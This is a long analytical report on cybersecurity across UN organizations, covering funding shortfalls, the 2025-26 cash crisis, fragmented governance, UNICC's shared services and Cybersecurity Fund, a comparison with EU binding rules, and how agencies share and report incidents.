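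A larger budget might not bring in more people, because an organization can buy a tool or hire a contractor fairly quickly, while a permanent post creates a cost for years and often needs a governing body's approval. WIPO's budget for 2026/27 is 3.2% larger than the previous one, but it adds no posts, only 10 temporary positions. In the Secretariat's central IT office, contractors make up 59% of the workforce, compared with an industry average of 55%. Neither example is specific to security staff, but both show how IT work can grow without a matching increase in permanent posts.

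Some of the new security money may also have been moved from elsewhere in the organization's budget. When a governing body holds the whole budget flat, an increase for security has to come from something else, often another part of IT. If the IT department postpones replacing an old server to pay for a security monitoring tool, the organization may be no safer. The inspectors doubted that such transfers could continue for long.

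Threats were growing as well. One organization said that the cost of protecting itself had tripled over two two-year budget periods, or about 32% a year. A budget that rose by 10% a year would have fallen further and further behind. The inspectors feared that budgets were falling behind more widely, as attackers became more skilled and UN bodies relied more on their computers.

These complaints qualify the inspectors' advice about where the money goes. A large IT department can cut unused licences and spend the savings on something better, but an organization with one part-time security officer has little to reallocate, and that officer may have no time to work out which safeguards matter most. An organization needs a few competent people before it can spend money well. Total spending is a poor measure of protection, but a particular purchase can still make a clear difference. For example,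 an organization that pays for someone to watch its systems at night will probably discover some attacks hours earlier.

A security chief could make a better argument for funding by identifying one weakness, estimating the harm it might cause and asking for the cost of fixing it, without relying on what other organizations spend. The inspectors recommended a very similar approach. They wanted each request to be based on a risk assessment and a business case that set out the costs, benefits, expected savings and financial consequences of doing nothing.

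Governing bodies were generally more willing to pay when they received a convincing case of this kind. Such cases had succeeded in recent years at WIPO, UNHCR, ICAO and the International Labour Organization, among others. So part of the shortfall elsewhere may be due to weak or missing requests, as well as to unwilling member states.

A good business case takes expertise to prepare, so the organizations with the weakest security functions are the least able to explain what they lack and may remain weak. An outside expert hired for a few months could help them prepare the case at fairly low cost. In their comments on the review (United Nations), organizations noted that smaller entities lacked both money and skills and could benefit from more shared services.

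### Budgets on the wrong timetable

Most organizations pay for cybersecurity mainly from their regular budgets. Some add voluntary contributions, and very few rely on these alone. Regular funding is more predictable, which helps organizations keep permanent staff. Voluntary funding is more flexible, and donors may like paying for a specific improvement, but they can also stop contributing.

Regular budgets usually cover one or two years, which suits cybersecurity poorly. Replacing an old system or building a monitoring centre can take several years, so a project may need money from budgets that nobody has approved yet. A newly discovered flaw may need fixing within days, too soon to wait for the next budget.

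By about the middle of 2026, ACABQ was already examining the Secretariat's proposed budget for 2027. If a security team discovered in August 2026 that it needed a new tool, it would probably have to take the money from another activity or wait for a later budget.

A special fund can help with both problems, because it can hold money beyond the end of a budget period and release it when a need arises. WHO has one for IT infrastructure, and WIPO and the IAEA have funds they can use for major projects. UNICC (2024) describes a Cybersecurity Fund for the UN system, in line with the inspectors' third recommendation.

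Such a fund will not help much in an emergency if a committee that meets twice a year has to approve every payment. A one-off grant is also not enough for something that needs continuous work. A fund might pay $1 million for a system that collects security logs, but the organization would still have to employ people every year afterwards to read the alerts. If it cannot, much of the money will be wasted.

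### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

An approved budget authorizes the Secretariat to spend, but the cash depends on member states paying their dues. At the start of December 2025 they owed about $1.586 billion, according to *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (Mishra, 2025). Only 145 of the 193 states had paid in full for the year.

An old financial rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the General Assembly approved a budget of $100 and billed member states for that amount:

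1. By the end of the year, the states had paid only $80, and the Secretariat had spent all of it.
2. Compared with the approved budget, $20 was unspent, so the rule required the Secretariat to return $20 to member states as credits against future dues.
3. If the next budget was also $100, the Secretariat could ask for only $80 in new dues, although it had never received the $20 it was returning.

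The sums would balance if the late payers eventually paid. Until then, the Secretariat would have even less cash and might have to leave more of its budget unspent, which would create more credits. In October 2025 the Secretary-General told the Assembly's budget committee that a lack of funds had left 10% of the 2024 budget unspent, and that the share could reach 20% in 2025. He warned that the Secretariat might have to return $600 million in 2027 and called this "a race to bankruptcy", in the words of a United Nations press release.

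The Secretariat was cutting its budget at the same time. The Secretary-General first proposed $3.715 billion for 2026, then revised this to $3.238 billion under the UN80 reform programme. The revised proposal included 11,594 posts, which was 2,681 (18.8%) fewer than in 2025. The General Assembly adopted the budget without a vote on 30 December. It came to $3.45 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. This was about $210 million more than the revised proposal and about $265 million less than the original.

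The published totals do not show how many of the lost posts involved cybersecurity. Russia's representative asked for the title and job family of every affected post, which would have helped to show this. There is some cause for concern, because the Secretary-General said that the biggest cuts fell on support and back-office functions, which would normally include IT. He also told the committee that posts were vacant because people had left and the Secretariat had no money to replace them, not because of strategic priorities.

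Unplanned vacancies are especially dangerous for small security teams. A team of 40 translators can cover most of a departing colleague's work, though more slowly, but if the only person who understands the alarm system leaves, the organization may be unable to respond to an alarm. A planned cut of the same size would at least give managers a chance to keep that post.

The cash shortage has had some documented effects on IT. The Secretariat's central IT office charges other departments for many of its services, and some paid late because of the shortage. In 2025 the office tried recovering costs through the payroll, but late payments continued for services not tied to staff. The shortage also made the finances harder to follow, because the Secretariat had to shorten its reports to save money. It gave this as the reason its 2025 progress report on IT did not explain in detail how it had met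 each of the General Assembly's requests.

Meanwhile, the share of users who fell for fake phishing messages in the Secretariat's exercises rose from 11% in 2024 to 32% in the reporting period covering the first half of 2025. The share who did so repeatedly rose from 1% to 3.7%. Some UN security officers had told the inspectors a few years earlier that about 5% was acceptable.

There is not enough evidence to blame this rise on the budget. The Secretariat told ACABQ that AI had increased the risk of phishing and that other public bodies and companies were seeing similar trends. The test messages may also have been harder to recognize than those of the year before. Whatever the cause, the Secretariat needs to put more effort into training and technical safeguards while it is short of money and staff.

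In mid-2026 the General Assembly changed the rule on crediting unspent money to member states. The Secretariat now returns this money only if it received the cash, and any credit first reduces what the member state owes. ISHR's *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis* reports the UN Controller's estimate that this will reduce the amount to be returned over a year by $1.1 billion. ISHR is a human rights organization that had campaigned to suspend these credits.

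The change should stop the Secretariat from having to return money it never received, but it does not make member states pay. The United States still owed $2 billion in early May 2026. By 30 June, 119 states had paid their dues for the year in full, but the United States and China, which together account for 42% of the regular budget, had not. A security chief in the Secretariat may therefore still get approval for a post and then be unable to fill it.

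WIPO is much less exposed to this risk, because fees for patents, trademarks and designs bring in 96% of its income. Member states' contributions make up only 35.2 million of the 945 million francs it expects for 2026/27. But WIPO forecasts 2.8% less income than in its previous budget, mainly because it expects less from international patent application fees. It still plans a small surplus, so late payments by a few governments are less likely to leave a security post empty.

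## Fragmentation and shared defence

The UN system's cybersecurity is fragmented in the sense that no person or body has the power to set and enforce a security baseline for all its organizations. WIPO can afford to protect its own systems, but it cannot make any other UN organization do the same.

Fragmentation is different from diversity, which can be useful. An aid agency whose staff work from phones in the field needs different tools from a patent office. Organizations that run different software are also less likely to be compromised by the same flaw at the same time. Flores Callejas and colleagues accepted that different industry standards could suit different organizations, and wanted a minimum level of protection for everyone rather than a single standard.

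A baseline can leave room for choice. It might require a second login step for every account that staff can reach from the internet, but let each organization choose between phone codes and physical keys. Conversely, the system would still be fragmented if all the organizations bought the same firewall but nobody could make them install its updates.

### Where authority stops

UN organizations have discussed a common approach to cybersecurity for over 30 years. An inter-agency committee published joint security guidelines in 1992, and official records from 2010 include a warning of a "possible cybertsunami". The chief executives endorsed a framework on cybersecurity and cybercrime in 2013 and a coordination plan followed in 2014, both mainly about helping governments. No organization mentioned either document to the inspectors.

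A proposal for the whole system may have to pass through four bodies:

1. UNISSIG, which dates from 2011, brings together the security chiefs, or an IT officer where an organization has no security chief. It holds a yearly symposium and sets up working groups.
2. The Digital and Technology Network, made up of the heads of IT, decides whether to endorse UNISSIG's recommendations.
3. The High-level Committee on Management deals with administration across the system.
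4. The Chief Executives Board, which the Secretary-General chairs, brings together the heads of the organizations.

Suppose the security chiefs agree that every organization should require a second login step. The heads of IT would probably endorse this, as they have endorsed most of UNISSIG's recommendations, sometimes with changes. But specific security proposals rarely reach the management committee. Even if the proposal reached the board and every chief executive approved it, the board could not enforce it. Each chief executive would still have to introduce and fund the rule in their own organization.

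About two thirds of the organizations told the inspectors that UNISSIG was effective in promoting cooperation, but only one third thought it created momentum at the higher levels. One reason is that some members run whole departments while others hold entry-level professional posts, so they differ greatly in how far they can commit their organizations. UNISSIG also reports to the heads of IT, as most CISOs do inside their own organizations, which creates the same potential conflict of interest.

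Few supported letting UNISSIG report directly to the management committee. Opponents thought the UN already had too many networks and task forces, and that the existing route was adequate. The inspectors did not propose changing the structure, but asked for some way for UNISSIG to give strategic direction in its own right. Direct reporting might save time, but the reports would still go to the same board, which cannot compel anyone to act.

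### Four attempts at a common defence

Around 2013 the network of IT heads issued a road map for a UN computer incident response team, a group of specialists who would help any organization contain an attack. The 2014 plan also encouraged chief executives to set one up. The team was never set up because the organizations could not agree on how to fund it.

The same network's 2017 records include a request for a system-wide cybersecurity strategy to make practices more consistent. The inspectors found no sign that anyone had taken it much further.

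In 2018 and 2019, about 20 organizations took part in two pilot rounds of a proposed yearly survey of security measures, but the proposal did not win the collective support of senior managers. Opponents argued that the organizations were too different for a collective assessment to mean much. They were also unwilling to share their internal assessments, even as part of a combined result.

The argument about differences has some merit, because a small body with little to hide might rank last in maturity and still have all the protection it needs. The secrecy argument is weaker, because an attacker could learn little about any one organization from an average for 20. Organizations with advanced defences were the most supportive of efforts to raise the common level. They may have worried more about other organizations' weak defences, or had less reason to be embarrassed about their own.

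More recently, UNISSIG studied a shared security operations centre. Its members could not easily agree on how to divide the cost, how to include organizations that already had a centre, or whom to help first if an attack hit many organizations at once. Deciding whom to help first is particularly hard. If an attack locks the files of a food agency and a telecommunications agency at the same time, the food agency's need may be more urgent even if the other agency pays more. Someone would need the authority to decide, and no one in the UN system has it.

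Less ambitious projects have also had trouble. UNISSIG developed the core of a common training course, and several organizations adopted shared material. Others argued strongly against a standard course, partly because the material took so long to agree on that it was soon obsolete. Many organizations also hired the same companies for the same work, such as audits and risk assessments, but vetted and paid them separately. Twenty organizations had signed an agreement to recognize each other's procurement procedures, but only a handful said they benefited from such arrangements for cybersecurity.

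Suppliers can therefore charge UN bodies different prices for the same service. Joint purchasing would be a sensible place to start, because no organization would have to reveal its weaknesses or give up control of its network.

### Is the system as strong as its weakest link?

The case for a baseline rests largely on the idea that weak protection in one organization endangers the others. In the inspectors' words, the UN system "is as strong as its weakest link". The argument has four steps:

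1. UN organizations are connected to one another.
2. An intruder who breaks into one organization can use those connections to enter another, which is called lateral movement.
3. An organization cannot close itself off from its partners and still do its work.
4. So a weak organization endangers all the others, however well they protect themselves.

UN organizations are connected through shared systems, and some of these connections are growing. The number of organizations in the UN Digital ID, a system for sharing verified information about staff, had risen from six to ten by the end of 2025. A joint payments platform served more than 13 agencies and processed over 100,000 transactions a month, according to UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025*.

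Lateral movement does not require a direct link between two networks. Suppose an intruder steals the password of a project officer at a small agency:

1. The intruder reads the officer's email and finds a conversation with a colleague at UNHCR about a joint budget.
2. The intruder replies from the officer's real account, with a link to a "revised budget".
3. The link opens a fake login page, where the colleague types a password.
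4. The intruder logs in to UNHCR's systems as the colleague.

The colleague would probably have been more suspicious of a stranger. UNHCR's email filters might also have blocked a message from an unknown address.

In its 2024 paper on the Cybersecurity Fund, UNICC reported seeing coordinated attacks on several UN entities at once. This is good evidence that the organizations share attackers, but weaker evidence of lateral movement between them, because an attacker can send the same phishing email to ten organizations without using one organization's network to enter another's.

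A well-run organization can do more than the third step implies. UNHCR could require a physical security key at each login, so that the stolen password would be useless by itself. It could also separate its networks, so that an intruder who reached the budget files could not reach the refugee database. Under a stricter approach called "zero trust", systems check each user and device before granting access, even when the request comes from inside the network or from a partner. UNICC followed this principle when it upgraded networks for two UN bodies in Bonn.

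Some invented numbers show how much separation can achieve. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of breaking directly into a strong organization, and a 20% chance of breaking into each of its weaker partners. The strong organization's total risk then depends on how many partners it has and how often an intruder can get across from them:

| Connections | Strong organization's yearly risk |
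|---|---|
| No partners | 2% |
| One weak partner, and nothing stops the intruder from crossing | About 22% |
| One weak partner, and separation stops 19 intruders in 20 | About 3% |
| 20 weak partners, with the same separation | About 20% |

If nothing stops the intruder, the strong organization is as exposed as its weak partner. UNICC claimed that this was true of the UN system, where without a baseline the risk would remain as high in the best-equipped bodies as in the worst. That is too strong, because good separation removes most of the extra risk from any one partner. But with 20 partners much of the risk returns, since an intruder has 20 ways to approach. (The calculation assumes that break-ins at different partners are independent, which is unlikely if one attacker targets them all.)

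Separation also cannot protect data that an organization has already shared. If a food agency holds a copy of UNHCR's list of refugees in a camp, an intruder can steal the list from the agency without entering UNHCR's systems. This risk is probably a better argument for a baseline than lateral movement is, because UNHCR cannot reduce it by spending more on its own defences.

The weakest-link claim is not literally true, but even a strong organization has good reason to care about its partners' security. It should cut the connections it does not need, share less data, and press its remaining partners to meet a minimum security standard. An AI inspectorate could go further than most UN bodies by keeping its findings on a network with no connection to its partners.

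### One provider for many organizations

UNICC comes closest to providing a common defence in practice. The United Nations, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and WHO founded it in 1971 to process data, and it still operates under WHO's administrative rules. It had about 70 clients for all its services in 2021 and 136 partners and clients in 2025, including some outside the UN.

In January 2021 UNICC offered 13 cybersecurity services, which brought in 6.1% of its funding. Their past and current clients included 45 organizations, among them 20 of the 28 that the JIU covers, but not the UN Secretariat. Threat intelligence was the most popular service, used by 17 of the 28. It collects warnings from governments, companies and UN bodies and passes on those relevant to the UN. Only five of the 28 had used the shared security operations centre, and only one had used the central log service. Organizations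 were apparently more willing to receive warnings from UNICC than to let it monitor their systems.

Growth since then is harder to measure. UNICC says in the text of its biennial report that its cybersecurity services cover more than 70 UN entities, but a chart in the same report appears to show 48 organizations protected in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. The two figures may be based on different services or on different ways of counting parts of the same organization. UNICC monitored more than 120,000 user accounts and 100,000 devices in 2025, so at least some of its clients now trust it to monitor their systems closely.

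Clients gave the inspectors ratings of the quality of UNICC's cybersecurity services that ranged from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", and about as many clients were severely critical as highly appreciative. Supporters valued its knowledge of the UN and its lack of a profit motive, while critics thought private companies offered better expertise for less money. Some critics also found its prices hard to understand. UNICC had also made clients buy services in bundles that included parts they did not need, a practice it reportedly ended in 2019.

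By 2025, 94% of respondents to UNICC's own survey were satisfied or very satisfied with its cybersecurity services. This is probably a real improvement, since several clients had already told the inspectors that UNICC's expertise had grown rapidly. But a survey of partners is unlikely to reach organizations that left or never joined, which may well include its harshest critics.

UNICC attends UNISSIG meetings as an observer, without a vote or the right to put items on the agenda. It told the inspectors that it could not promote its services or ask for feedback there, and some officials saw it more as a vendor than a partner. Since 2019 it has held its own yearly conference, where clients discuss many of the same subjects, and the inspectors feared that the two forums would duplicate each other's work. UNISSIG can recommend shared services but has no staff to build them. The staff who could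 do so work at UNICC, which takes its instructions from a management committee of its own partner organizations.

Some organizations suggested making UNICC's services compulsory. The inspectors disagreed, because this would create an artificial monopoly and stop organizations from choosing what suited them. A baseline does not require compulsory use of UNICC, since an organization could meet the same minimum through UNICC, a private company or its own staff.

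### If the shared provider fails

An intruder who took over a shared provider might reach many of its clients at once. Suppose 20 organizations defend themselves separately, and each has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, two will be breached each year. Now suppose they move to a shared provider, and the only remaining risk is a 2% yearly chance that an intruder takes over the provider and reaches all 20. The average falls to 0.4 organizations breached a year, but any breach affects all 20 at once.

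This would be a good trade for most UN bodies, but it might be a bad one for the system as a whole if the organizations rely on one another in an emergency, because none would be left to help. An organization with exceptionally sensitive data might do better alone if it can afford strong defences. A provider can reduce the danger by keeping each client's systems separate and by collecting alerts without access to the underlying files. Clients can keep backups that the provider cannot reach.

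A local disaster can also threaten UNICC services that dozens of organizations depend on. More than half of UNICC's staff work in Valencia, Spain. When floods devastated the province in 2024, UNICC had to respond quickly to protect vital systems and keep services running.

### Waiting for others to join

UNICC works on cost recovery, so its clients together pay what a service costs and UNICC makes no profit. If a service costs $1 million a year and has five clients, each pays $200,000. If it has 20 clients, each pays $50,000. (The example assumes equal shares and a fixed total cost, although in practice each new client also adds some work.)

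Low prices therefore depend on many clients joining, which many agencies cannot afford to do until prices fall. Suppose the five original clients are large, and 15 small agencies can each afford at most $60,000. If one small agency joins alone, the price per client falls only to about $167,000. At least 12 must join together to bring it below $60,000. Each has good reason to wait for the others, so the service may remain expensive even though all 20 organizations would benefit from sharing it.

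Starting a new service is harder still, because clients have to pay for its development before it exists. Large organizations can do this more easily, so they have more influence over what UNICC builds. In 2020 UNICC set up an informal advisory group for its cybersecurity services with the three clients that paid the most: UNDP, UNHCR and the Food and Agriculture Organization. A small agency that needs a different service may have to wait until a richer one needs it too.

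Donors could solve this problem at a fairly low cost. In the example, they could guarantee a price of $50,000 from the start. With only the five large clients, donors would have to cover a gap of $750,000 a year. The gap would fall to $400,000 with 12 clients and disappear with 20. The inspectors recommended something similar, a trust fund that they thought could become "a game changer". The fund would pay for the development of new services and subsidize existing ones until more organizations joined.

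### The Cybersecurity Fund

UNICC opened a separate account for contributions in 2022, within the deadline in recommendation 3. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/243 in December 2023, a few months after the deadline in recommendation 4. The Assembly noted the JIU review "with appreciation", asked the Secretary-General to carry out the relevant recommendations, and invited the other executive heads to do the same. The passage UNICC quotes from the resolution supports the recommendations in general but does not directly invite states to give money.

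UNICC launched the fund in April 2024, and its director spoke of a "crucial need to develop a baseline defense for the UN system", as UNICC reported. It planned to spend the money on four things:

- extending threat intelligence to every UN body;
- a system-wide capacity to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, much like the team planned around 2013;
- common measures to protect personal data;
- research on new threats, including those from AI and quantum computers.

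UNICC reported, as evidence of need, that the cyberattacks it detected on the UN system rose by 500% between 2021 and 2023. Attacks probably did increase, but UNICC also reported a 500% rise in the use of its cybersecurity services over four years. A provider that monitors more systems will detect more attacks even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

Luxembourg became the first donor in July 2024, pledging €2.5 million for 2024 to 2028 (UNICC, 2024). Spain made a pledge in 2025, but UNICC's biennial report doesn't give the amount. The report names no other donors, and it describes both contributions as pledges, which don't show how much money has arrived.

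Luxembourg's pledge averages €500,000 a year. This could make a real difference to one service of the size in the example above, but it is very small beside UNICC's budget of $260.1 million for 2024 and 2025, and could hardly pay for all four of the fund's purposes across the UN system. UNICC at first decided to accept money only from governments, because it buys services from technology companies and wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. That seems wise, but it limits the fund to governments that are already cutting or delaying other payments to the UN.

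The inspectors wanted the fund's rules to include consultation with the inter-agency bodies, so that the money would serve the whole system and not just UNICC's clients. UNICC planned a first governance committee with representatives of donors and of its own governing structure. UNISSIG would have no automatic place on such a committee, though it is the group best able to judge which services the system needs. Giving it a seat would be an easy way to connect the UN's security chiefs with UNICC, which builds shared services.

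### A private cloud and the UN80 reform

In January 2025 UNICC launched UNIQCloud, a private cloud for sensitive data and essential systems of the UN and other international organizations. A private cloud lets organizations run software and store data on someone else's computers, which are reserved for a limited group. UNIQCloud runs on open-source software, and the organizations that use it help oversee it and approve its costs.

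UNICC also has legal protections that a commercial provider does not. It says that it shares the privileges and immunities of its founding organizations and extends them to the data it hosts. This could help if a government used a court order to demand a UN agency's files, but it would do little to stop a government from stealing them. UNIQCloud's security against theft depends on how well UNICC separates its clients, controls its own administrators and detects intruders. Bringing sensitive data from many organizations together would also make UNIQCloud a more attractive target.

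The UN80 reform programme is a further reason for organizations to share technology. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head and the chair of UNICC's management committee, writes in UNICC's biennial report that its approach "supports UN80 reform efforts" by making services more coherent and achieving economies of scale. Merging services could remove duplication. A flaw in a shared payroll system needs to be fixed only once, but if five agencies each run their own system, five teams have to fix the same flaw, and the smallest team may take months.

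But merging IT services mainly to save money could make security worse. If an organization with strong security moves onto a platform with several weaker ones before they agree on minimum protections, intruders gain new routes between them. Managers may also treat the separate systems' security staff as duplicates and cut most of their posts, just when the merged system needs more protection. Any merger plan should state who sets the minimum protections, who can disconnect an organization that does not meet them, and how much of the savings will go to security.

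### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union (EU) had a similar problem and passed a law to address it. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that EU bodies' preparedness did not match the threats they faced. Some spent far more on cybersecurity than others, and smaller bodies had no dedicated experts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation laying down measures for a high common level of cybersecurity* (2023) set common rules for all EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The regulation entered into force on 7 January 2024, according to the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board's *Annual Report 2024*.

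The regulation gave each body a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | What each body had to do |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | Review its cybersecurity and establish a framework of policies and responsibilities |
| 8 July 2025 | Assess its maturity, and repeat this at least every two years |
| 8 September 2025 | Take measures to manage the risks it had found |
| 8 January 2026 | Approve a cybersecurity plan |

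The measures must include protections such as a second login step as the norm, encryption and steps towards zero trust. Each body must also appoint a cybersecurity officer who reports regularly and directly to its highest level of management, access that many UN security chiefs lack. Bodies must report incidents to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' shared cybersecurity service. The rules do not cover networks that handle classified information, which have their own stricter rules.

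The regulation requires each body to spend an "adequate percentage" of its IT budget on cybersecurity. Its preamble suggests an indicative longer-term target of at least 10%. Each body must also assess whether its spending is proportionate to its risks. For the UN Secretariat, 10% of IT spending in 2024 would have been about $44 million, ten times the upper limit of the security chiefs' 2018 estimate.

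CERT-EU has more secure funding than UNICC. A separate line in the European Commission's budget funds its basic services to many EU bodies, and the other bodies pay a yearly share of the cost. CERT-EU charges separately only for extra services, such as round-the-clock monitoring. A small EU agency can therefore afford basic help without waiting for others to join.

The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board monitors compliance. It has 18 members, including one each from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and usually decides by simple majority. If a body breaks the rules, the board can take increasingly severe steps:

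1. It sends an opinion that identifies the gaps, and can add guidance on how to close them.
2. It issues a warning with a deadline, then a formal notification if the body does not do enough.
3. It recommends or requests an audit, and can inform the Court of Auditors.
4. In exceptional cases, it recommends that all EU bodies and member states temporarily stop sending data to the offender.

A body with a seat on the board cannot vote on measures against itself. The last step is only a recommendation, but a body that needs data from the Commission and national governments could hardly ignore the threat.

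The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) states that EU bodies met all the 2025 deadlines. However, they did not have to report specifically on the protective measures due in September, the requirement that matters most for security. In June 2025 the board was still discussing how to apply its enforcement powers, so those powers were largely untested.

EU bodies had reported eight significant incidents by early November 2025, fewer than in 2024. With such small numbers, the fall could easily be due to chance. CERT-EU also found that state-sponsored attackers from at least four countries were breaking into EU bodies, sometimes through previously unknown flaws. Common rules had not kept out the most capable attackers, though it would be unreasonable to expect that within two years.

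EU bodies also varied so much that they had difficulty reporting their maturity with a single model, the same problem that had helped to stop the UN's maturity survey. The board kept the assessments and asked a technical group to revise the method. This suggests that UN managers were right about the difficulty but gave up too easily.

EU institutions still lacked enough cybersecurity staff after the rules were introduced, either. An earlier assessment concluded that they would need about 75% more by 2027, and the board still considered the gap substantial at the end of 2025. Cooperation has helped somewhat, as more than 70 EU bodies have been able to hire outside experts through a single set of contracts since May 2025. UN organizations have found this kind of joint purchasing very difficult.

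The UN cannot simply copy the regulation. The European Parliament and the Council can pass laws that bind every EU institution, while the General Assembly has no such power over the specialized agencies. Each agency's governing body could adopt the same baseline separately, but this would probably take years, and some might refuse.

It would be more practical to make the baseline a condition of joining a shared system. The organizations behind the system could agree to admit only those that meet certain minimum protections, and to disconnect any that stop meeting them. For example, an agency might have to introduce a second login step for all its staff before joining the UN Digital ID. It could still refuse, but it would then have to manage without the shared system.

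## Incident sharing and the record of breaches

An organization that discovers an intruder has to decide whom to tell. Suppose a food agency finds that someone has used a stolen password to copy a list of aid recipients. It can do any of four things, which people often run together as "incident sharing":

1. It can send sister agencies the technical signs of the attack, such as the address of the fake login page that captured the password.
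2. It can report the theft to the governments on its governing body.
3. It can report the theft to the police or the cybersecurity agency of the country where it has its offices.
4. It can tell the people on the list.

These audiences need different information. Sister agencies need to know how the intruder got in, but not whose data the intruder took or which agency was the victim. The aid recipients need to know what the intruder took, but not the address of the login page. An agency may therefore have a good reason to withhold information from one audience but not from another. For example, it could refuse to let the police examine its servers and still warn every other agency within an hour.

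### Warning other agencies

Early warnings are valuable because the same attackers target many UN organizations. An attacker might send the same phishing message to 20 organizations over a week, with a 10% chance of stealing a password from each. If nobody shared a warning, the attacker would succeed at two organizations on average. If the first organization to receive the message recognized it and passed on the address of the fake page, the other 19 could block it, which would prevent 1.9 break-ins on average for a few minutes' work.

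The organization that sends the warning gets almost none of this benefit. It has already dealt with the message, and it runs some risk that outsiders will learn it was a target. Each organization therefore has a reason to receive warnings and send none, unless it expects the others to send warnings in return.

In October 2020 UNICC's management committee adopted a resolution to make sharing more regular. It asked all partners and clients to send information about threats and incidents to UNICC's threat-sharing service, anonymously if they preferred. Flores Callejas and colleagues welcomed the resolution but learned that organizations were not yet fully applying it. This may partly have been because only a few months had passed. But the resolution was also only a request, whereas EU bodies are legally required to report significant incidents to CERT-EU.

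Most organizations the inspectors surveyed favoured closer cooperation on threat information. Some also wanted to share details of how they had responded to attacks and recovered from them, but others objected because of confidentiality. The objection is reasonable because these details go beyond information about the attacker, such as the address of a fake login page. They reveal which systems failed and how long the defenders took to notice, which an intruder could use to plan the next attack.

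The security chiefs also share information informally, through an instant messaging channel that UNISSIG set up for its members. Members told the inspectors that they used it actively in their daily work. Messaging colleagues is quicker than filing an official report, but it does not produce a count of incidents that anyone could study later.

Anonymity has limits in such a small group. If a warning describes a fake version of a form that only one agency uses, every reader will know which agency was the target. If an intruder is reading one recipient's email, the warning may also reveal that someone has discovered the attack. Organizations should send their most sensitive warnings through a system separate from ordinary email.

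### Reporting to governing bodies

Organizations did not systematically inform their governing bodies of incidents, and few had decided in advance when to do so. Managers usually decided case by case, considering how severe the incident was, how it affected the organization's work and negotiations between governments, and whether it was likely to become public.

Publicity understandably matters in deciding whether to tell member states about a breach, since no executive head wants ambassadors to learn of it from a newspaper. But when a spy quietly copies files, the breach is unlikely to become public, so member states may be least likely to hear about the attacks that do the most political damage.

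Managers have some good reasons to say little about breaches. A detailed report could expose weaknesses that the organization has not yet fixed, perhaps to the government behind the attack. Managers may also fear that admitting weaknesses will cost them funding.

Organizations that had been open with their governing bodies advised others not to be afraid of doing the same. They thought losing their reputation and donors' confidence was a greater danger than the embarrassment of admitting an attack. This advice may be somewhat one-sided, because an organization that lost a donor after a disclosure would be less eager to recommend it. But member states that never hear of an attack have little reason to pay for better defences.

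Security experts told the inspectors that the best time to inform a governing body was after the organization understood the incident but before it had fully resolved it. An immediate report could interfere with efforts to remove the intruder, and governments might doubt managers' honesty if they waited until the incident was over.

Flores Callejas and colleagues wanted each organization to decide in advance what would trigger a report and who would do what. They also suggested that governing bodies agree on rules for their own conduct, to make a serious attack less likely to become a political dispute. A simple protocol might require the executive head to tell the chair of the governing body within three days of confirming a serious intrusion, and to give all members a summary once the intruder was out.

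### Reporting to national authorities

About a third of the organizations said they reported incidents to national law enforcement, but few did so routinely. Most of those that had dealt with national authorities had no fixed policy. Many preferred to contact them informally, and did so only after a significant attack that was likely to affect the host country or seriously damage the organization's reputation. Few wanted to make the practice more systematic.

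Legal immunity explains some of this reluctance, since UN organizations have no duty to report incidents to national authorities or to hand over sensitive data. Security staff often poorly understood what the law required. Officials also doubted that an investigation would identify the attacker, and feared that it would disrupt their work or expose confidential files. Authorities in some countries may lack the skills to help. Some officials acknowledged that their organizations often simply neglected the option of reporting.

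Police can often do things that a UN agency cannot, such as requiring an internet company to hand over records or seizing a server that an attacker has rented. They may also know of other victims. But an agency that suspects its host country's intelligence service of an attack would be unwise to invite that country's police to examine its systems.

If the suspect is a staff member, the organization can waive their immunity and refer the case to their own country. Of the misconduct cases that the UN's Office of Legal Affairs referred in this way from 2007 until the review, only one involved a breach of information security. This may mean that UN staff rarely attack their employer's systems, or that organizations rarely catch those who do.

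The inspectors praised organizations that involved several departments in the decision. The affected programme assessed the damage and the risks of contacting the authorities, lawyers advised on immunity, and security staff supplied the evidence. Executive management then decided, and normally contacted the authorities through the country's diplomatic mission. This process is sensible for deciding whether to support a prosecution, but it may be too slow if an internet company deletes its records after a few weeks. An organization could agree in advance that its security chief may ask the authorities to preserve evidence while the others deliberate.

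### Telling the people affected

People whose data an intruder has copied may be able to protect themselves, even though they usually cannot help the organization defend itself. A refugee might change phone numbers, stay somewhere else for a while or distrust a caller who knows too much, and these precautions work better the sooner the refugee hears of the breach. The organization can tell people what the intruder took without describing how, so the argument about exposing weaknesses applies less here, at least once the organization has closed the intruder's way in.

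Uncertainty is a better reason to delay warning people. In the first days after an attack, an agency may not know whether the intruder copied 2,000 records or 2 million. Warning everyone could frighten people away from food or medical care they need, but if the agency warns too few, others would wrongly assume their data is safe.

Two aid organizations outside the UN have disclosed security problems early. The Norwegian Refugee Council (2026) announced a potential security problem on 29 April, while it still had no confirmation that its systems or data were affected. In 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross announced the theft of data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people in the same week that it detected the attack, according to SecurityWeek. Both organizations serve people in much the same danger as those UN aid agencies serve, so early disclosure is feasible in this kind of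 work.

The UN's chief executives adopted common principles on personal data and privacy in 2018, and each organization then had to turn them into its own rules. Flores Callejas and colleagues left the subject out of their review, but thought it worrying enough to deserve a separate critical review.

### Why few reported incidents do not mean low risk

The inspectors asked organizations to rate the effects of past incidents on a scale from insignificant to severe. They almost always answered "minor" or "insignificant". Data leaks had done the most harm, followed by political and reputational damage, but only one or two organizations called these effects "major" and none called them "severe". Direct financial losses, such as fraudulent transfers, were small.

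Yet 11 organizations confirmed that they had recently suffered at least one major cyberattack that affected their operations. Others did not tell the inspectors about such attacks, even though the attacks were already public. Hardly any organizations reported a major impact, which is odd when so many had suffered a major attack. They may have been rating their typical incidents rather than their worst ones, or playing down the damage.

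The low ratings are more believable for money than for data. An accountant will probably notice when a thief transfers money out of an account, because the balance falls, whereas a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, which makes the theft harder to notice.

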